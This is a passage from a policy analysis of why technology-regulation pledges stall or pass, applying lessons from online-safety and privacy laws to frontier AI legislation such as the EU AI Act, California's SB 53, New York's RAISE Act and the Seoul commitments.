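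Changes in who held office explain the timing of cuts better than any other cause here. Nicky Morgan abandoned Britain's age checks within three months of taking over. Michelle Donelan announced the end of the duty on lawful content five weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. The European Commission withdrew the ePrivacy Regulation about ten weeks after new commissioners arrived. Critics had been arguing against all three measures for months or years. A new minister has no personal stake in a predecessor's text, so it is easier for them to concede.

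India fits the pattern less closely, because its new minister took 13 months to withdraw the bill. Australia's age limit survived a change of minister, helped by a deadline that Parliament had written into the Act.

Bundling measures together can delay them or speed them up. A broad pledge picks up new opponents with every subject that ministers add to it. Canada's platform rules were held up by an argument about hate crime, and Britain's AI bill became tied to copyright. But a short clause with few opponents gains from joining a large bill. The deepfake offence became law sooner because Charlotte Owen attached it to a data bill that was already well advanced.

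### What scandals can speed up

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tests whether scandals increase support for regulating technology companies. The researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and in a second wave had some of them read real news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, readers of the coverage became more supportive of regulation and thought the issue more important. Anger accounted for part of this shift. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action on it.

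The experiment measured opinions, which are several steps away from a statute. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Culpepper and Taeku Lee about what happens next. One of their examples is the 2010 American banking reform. Senate investigators published emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged an investment the bank was selling to clients. Republicans still disliked the reform, but they stopped blocking it within days because they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to move opinion more than a plain account of what a company had done, but they mostly did not.

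The Grok scandal had a similar effect on Britain's unused deepfake offence. LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash* quotes the justice secretary, David Lammy, on the government's promise to "fast-track" the work. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), which had campaigned for the offence, puts the number of sexualised images involved at 3 million.

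Outrage had much less effect where no agreed text was ready. MediaPolicy.ca says the memory of Amanda Todd looms over Canada's Bill C-34. She was a British Columbia teenager who died by suicide in 2012 after online abuse, and 14 years later Canada still has no law on platforms' general duties. In the United States, internal documents from Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok were unsealed during trials in early 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tougher rules, says they confirmed that the companies had knowingly designed addictive products. Soon afterwards, a House committee approved the US bill without the duty of care by 29 votes to 23.

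A scandal may also push ministers towards whichever bill can still be amended. In Britain in 2026 that was the cyber security bill, which ministers had not designed for the leading AI developers that the manifesto had promised to regulate. Reforms won after a scandal do not always last either. Culpepper pointed out that in 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of the 2010 reform, among them Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

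### When one cause works through another

Observers disagree about what stopped the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) blamed a "fierce tech lobby" led by Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Public Knowledge pointed to the Speaker's concerns about free speech. *Whatever happened to the Kids Online Safety Act*, an article reprinted by BusinessGhana, connects the two explanations by saying that Meta and Google reportedly used culture-war issues to create opposition on both the left and the right.

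These accounts could all be true. Bloomberg Government's *Online Safety Measures for Children Face Broad Opposition Lobby* describes an opposition that included LGBTQ+ advocates and technology nonprofits, and a company can pay to spread objections that others raised sincerely. An argument is therefore not wrong just because a lobbyist is behind it.

The British duty on lawful content was dropped after a longer chain of events. Its vague definition gave the free-speech objection much of its force. Slow preparation left the bill unfinished when Boris Johnson resigned, and the ministers who followed agreed with the critics. A clearer definition, an earlier bill or a more stable government might each have saved the duty, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

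### Stalls that prevented bad law

Some of these promises deserved to stall, at least in their first form. The clearest example is Canada's 2021 plan, with its 24-hour deadline for judging any flagged post. Europeans who value the limits judges have set on storing everyone's phone records may be better off with the old Directive than with the Council's version of the regulation.

Scrutiny also improved Britain's Online Safety Bill. The joint committee on the 2021 draft heard more than 50 witnesses and received over 200 written submissions. According to the official notes, the government then wrote the priority criminal offences into the bill instead of leaving them to secondary legislation, as it had planned. It also extended the bill to every provider of online pornography. The draft had left out sites that publish only their own material, although the abandoned 2017 scheme had covered them.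 Slaughter and May's *Online Safety Act becomes law but with phased entry into force* reports that critics still called the finished Act "complex and incoherent".

Delay is justified when somebody uses it to fix a defect that could not be fixed sooner or after enactment. India's delay was not justified, because the 2018 draft gave citizens more protection than the Act that replaced it five years later. The delay to Britain's deepfake offence was justified for the two weeks in which peers removed the motive test, but not for the seven months after enactment, when the text did not change.

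*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for caution about new technology laws more generally, because large technology companies are ideally placed to obtain laws that benefit them. They have a great deal at stake, while each voter has very little. This is a fair warning about laws passed in haste, but the same imbalance exists during a long negotiation, which the companies' lawyers keep following after the public has stopped paying attention.

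Australia chose to legislate early, measure the results and then amend the law. This suits an age limit fairly well, because a platform can restore a teenager's account if the policy is mistaken. It would suit an order to weaken encryption much less, because criminals could copy private messages before Parliament corrected the error. Governments have the strongest reason to take longer when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

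## What the cases predict for governments' frontier AI commitments

Since 2023, governments other than Britain's have also signed declarations on frontier AI, introduced bills and, in a few places, passed laws. The nine promises compared above suggest which AI duties will become law, how late they will take effect and what will delay them. Existing AI laws fit some of these predictions and contradict others.

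### What governments and companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, either deliberate or accidental. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to deal with them. Unlike Labour's manifesto, the Declaration contained no promise to legislate.

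At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

The companies' promises were more specific. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies eventually signed, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Companies set their own thresholds, and no regulator had the power to check compliance.

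*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, collects later reviews of how companies behaved. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, reported in 2025 that only three of seven companies described substantive tests for abilities that could assist bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published safety information on the model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

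These critics can see only what companies publish, so they give a poor mark to a company that tests thoroughly in private. But publication was part of what the companies had promised.

### Laws in Europe and Canada

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers added duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act passed in June 2024. Since August 2025 every provider of such a model has had to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

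The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply that month. On 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as lifts from August 2028. The same package created the EU's ban on nudification apps. Lawmakers did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Companies could meet those duties by following a code they had helped to negotiate, whereas the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were late.

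The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, for example by letting judges order a company to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew it in the same work programme as the ePrivacy Regulation. heise online reports that negotiators had foreseen difficulties and in 2023 put some rules on software into a general directive on product liability. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who negotiated much of the EU's AI legislation, called the withdrawal a disaster that would benefit only large technology companies. Bitkom thought existing law was sufficient. Product liability mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone denied a loan by a biased system still needs another basis for a claim.

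Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to regulations. The bill would also have overhauled privacy law, and a Commons committee was still working on it when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Mark Carney's government chose not to bring the Act back in that form.

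### Laws in three American states

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists its most controversial requirements, which were that developers be able to shut a model down completely, put safety measures in place before training began, and hire an independent auditor every year. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 percent for a repeat. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

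A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Large developers must now publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and rules on training. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with the $50 million SB 1047 would have allowed.

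Newsom's stated objection does not explain these cuts, because SB 53 takes even less account of small models. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the computing threshold in public estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, with none from Anthropic or Google. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so the estimates may be wrong, but the threshold is a poor guide to which models are most capable.

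The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

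A lack of specificity might justify removing a vague ban, but not cutting fines tenfold. A wish to match California's law would explain both changes. The cuts also suited the industry, and Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they followed pressure from technology companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to follow the safety frameworks they publish and report critical incidents within 72 hours (Davis Polk, 2026). They must also register with the state's financial regulator, which has opened registration. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

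Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that goes further than California's and New York's, according to KPMG (2026). It requires independent audits, which lawmakers in both of those states had included at some stage and then dropped.

### Congress and the money behind the contest

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon afterwards that a Republican legislator in Michigan and Democrats in California and New York were proposing state rules on frontier AI.

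In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

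In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

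AI companies and their investors have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. It favours light national rules over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

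These sums show how much the donors care, but not whether the money changed any votes. Changes to the bills' wording are better evidence of influence. CSIS reports that the RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition, and that California's lawmakers added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

### Six predictions

The nine earlier cases suggest six predictions about frontier AI laws. The predictions are most useful for laws that have not yet passed, because anyone writing in December 2026 already knows what happened to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

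| Prediction | Cases behind it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to publish and report become law before powers to test or halt a model | Take It Down Act passed, Kids Online Safety Act stalled; Australia's age limit passed two years before its duty of care | Britain, Canada or Congress enacts a testing or stopping power before a reporting duty, or in the same Act |
| Legislators leave key terms to ministers, regulators or standards bodies | Ofcom's register, Australia's "reasonable steps", Canada's age limit | A new national law binds developers without any further rules or codes |
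| The main duty binds a year or more after enactment | British online safety, India, Australia's age limit, America's removal duty | A new national law binds developers within 12 months |
| An incident speeds up a law only if a finished text or an open bill is waiting | Grok and the deepfake offence; Kids Online Safety Act after companies' documents were unsealed | A government with neither enacts a law within six months of an incident |
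| A pledge stalls when ministers or sponsors join it to a subject with its own opponents | Canada's C-63; Britain's AI bill and copyright | Congress passes safety duties and an override of state laws in one Act by the end of 2027 |
| Governments exempt their own use | India's state exemptions; ePrivacy and national security | A law lets an independent regulator examine models that spies or soldiers use |

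The cases do not support a clear prediction about dependence on foreign firms, because Britain and Australia point in opposite directions.

### The British cyber clause, with dates

The clause on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could prove four of these predictions wrong. If the bill receives Royal Assent around the beginning of January 2027 with the clause intact, the AI rules will still need secondary legislation before they take effect. Many of the bill's reforms do, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

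Two earlier British laws suggest how long duties take to become binding after Royal Assent. The Online Safety Act's first main duties took effect after 17 months. Security rules for internet-connected devices took equally long, binding manufacturers from April 2024 under an Act that received Royal Assent in December 2022. The same interval would make the AI duties binding in about June 2028, four years after Labour's manifesto. On that timetable, ministers would consult in mid-2027 and put regulations before Parliament around the end of the year. If the duties bind any AI developer before January 2028, the prediction of a year's delay is wrong.

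The effect of an incident would depend on when it happened. If an AI agent cut off a town's water in March 2027, ministers would have no draft regulations to sign and could quickly do no more than shorten the consultation. If it happened that November, with the regulations nearly finished, ministers could bring them forward by several months. They were able to start the deepfake offence within weeks of the Grok scandal only because Parliament had already settled the text.

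The prediction about reporting and testing is the most likely to fail here. In early September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Britain still had no power to halt a model in November, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, which fits the prediction. But critics of the clause say it would let officials test developers' models. If that power takes effect before developers have to report incidents, or at the same time, the prediction fails for Britain.

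Ministers could also leave the clause's power unused, as they did with section 138 and the Care Act's cap. An election is due by August 2029. If regulations slip by a year from June 2028, they will arrive in this parliament's final weeks, or a new minister will decide whether to make them.

### How well the predictions fit the AI laws already passed

California and New York fit the first prediction closely, since both dropped stronger duties and ended with duties to publish and report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends starting with these lighter duties on the grounds that technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois then added audits, so a narrow law may prepare the way for a wider one.

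The EU is an exception. Its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and lawmakers passed those powers together with the reporting duty. They may have managed this because the bill could not lapse at an election and the EU's large market gives them less reason to fear that companies will leave.

The prediction about key terms holds for the EU, which has a voluntary code, and for Canada's lapsed Act. It fails for California, where SB 53 itself sets the thresholds and only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general do so. Lawmakers still left the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, for each company to answer in its own framework.

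California also contradicts the prediction of a year's delay. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models took nearly 14 months and the RAISE Act will take just over 12. The most likely reason for California's speed is that the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul, so SB 53 required little that was new. A better rule might be that only unfamiliar duties need a year, but that rule was made to fit California and needs to be tested on a new case.

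The incident that most clearly affected American policy came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A senior White House adviser talked about releasing such models only after they had been "proven safe". No bill was close to passing, and CSIS reports that the executive order that followed in June created a voluntary scheme for early government access. This fits the prediction, although an administration hostile to regulation might have chosen a voluntary scheme even if a bill had been ready.

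Canada's Act got stuck behind a privacy bill, which supports the prediction about bills that combine subjects. So far, the Obernolte and Trahan draft supports it too. But SB 53 passed even though it also provides for a public computing cluster, so an extra subject seems to hurt a bill only when it brings opponents with it.

Governments have exempted themselves, as predicted. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and the definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act leaves out the federal government's lawful activity. The RAISE Act is weak evidence, because a state has little power over federal agencies.

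### Where the comparison with earlier laws may fail

A law on frontier AI might cover a dozen developers, whereas Britain's online safety law had to suit many thousands of businesses. Having so few companies to cover makes a law easier to draft and quicker to consult on, but it also makes each company more important. CSIS points out that largely the same firms advise lawmakers in every jurisdiction, and one firm's refusal to release a model in a country would matter more than the loss of one social network.

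Frontier AI also changes faster than the technologies in the earlier cases. Canada's Act, which later lapsed, was drafted before ChatGPT's release, so its drafters could not have planned for what followed. Children lose some years of protection when an age limit is delayed, but the limit still makes sense afterwards. A computing threshold, by contrast, may be obsolete before it takes effect. Legislators who know this may leave even more to regulators than the earlier cases suggest.

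The predictions cover only new laws, and governments may be able to make some of the most important decisions about frontier AI without one, particularly on national security grounds. In most of the earlier cases, no powerful part of the state lost anything when a law stalled. But defence and intelligence agencies want to know what new models can do, and they can often act without a new statute. By mid-2026 the US government had agreements to test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. That June, its export controls on Anthropic's models also stopped foreign citizens from using a model, although Congress had not yet required any developer to report an incident.

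Free-speech objections to frontier AI laws should be weaker, because requiring companies to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons does not restrict what its users may say. Companies could still argue that mandatory reports force them to speak. In the United States, the dispute may instead be about whether one state can regulate a national market. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's RAISE Act is more likely than California's SB 53 to survive such a challenge, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

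Finally, some developers ask for rules. OpenAI publicly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic proposed a transparency law in 2025 that any government could adopt. Few social media companies did the same when Britain and Canada began their online safety laws. But Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged the European Commission not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Like the Take It Down Act, the state AI laws that passed most easily required little more than companies were already doing. Developers' support should therefore speed up laws that require them to publish and report information, but it is unlikely to help much in passing a law that lets a government keep a model off the market.
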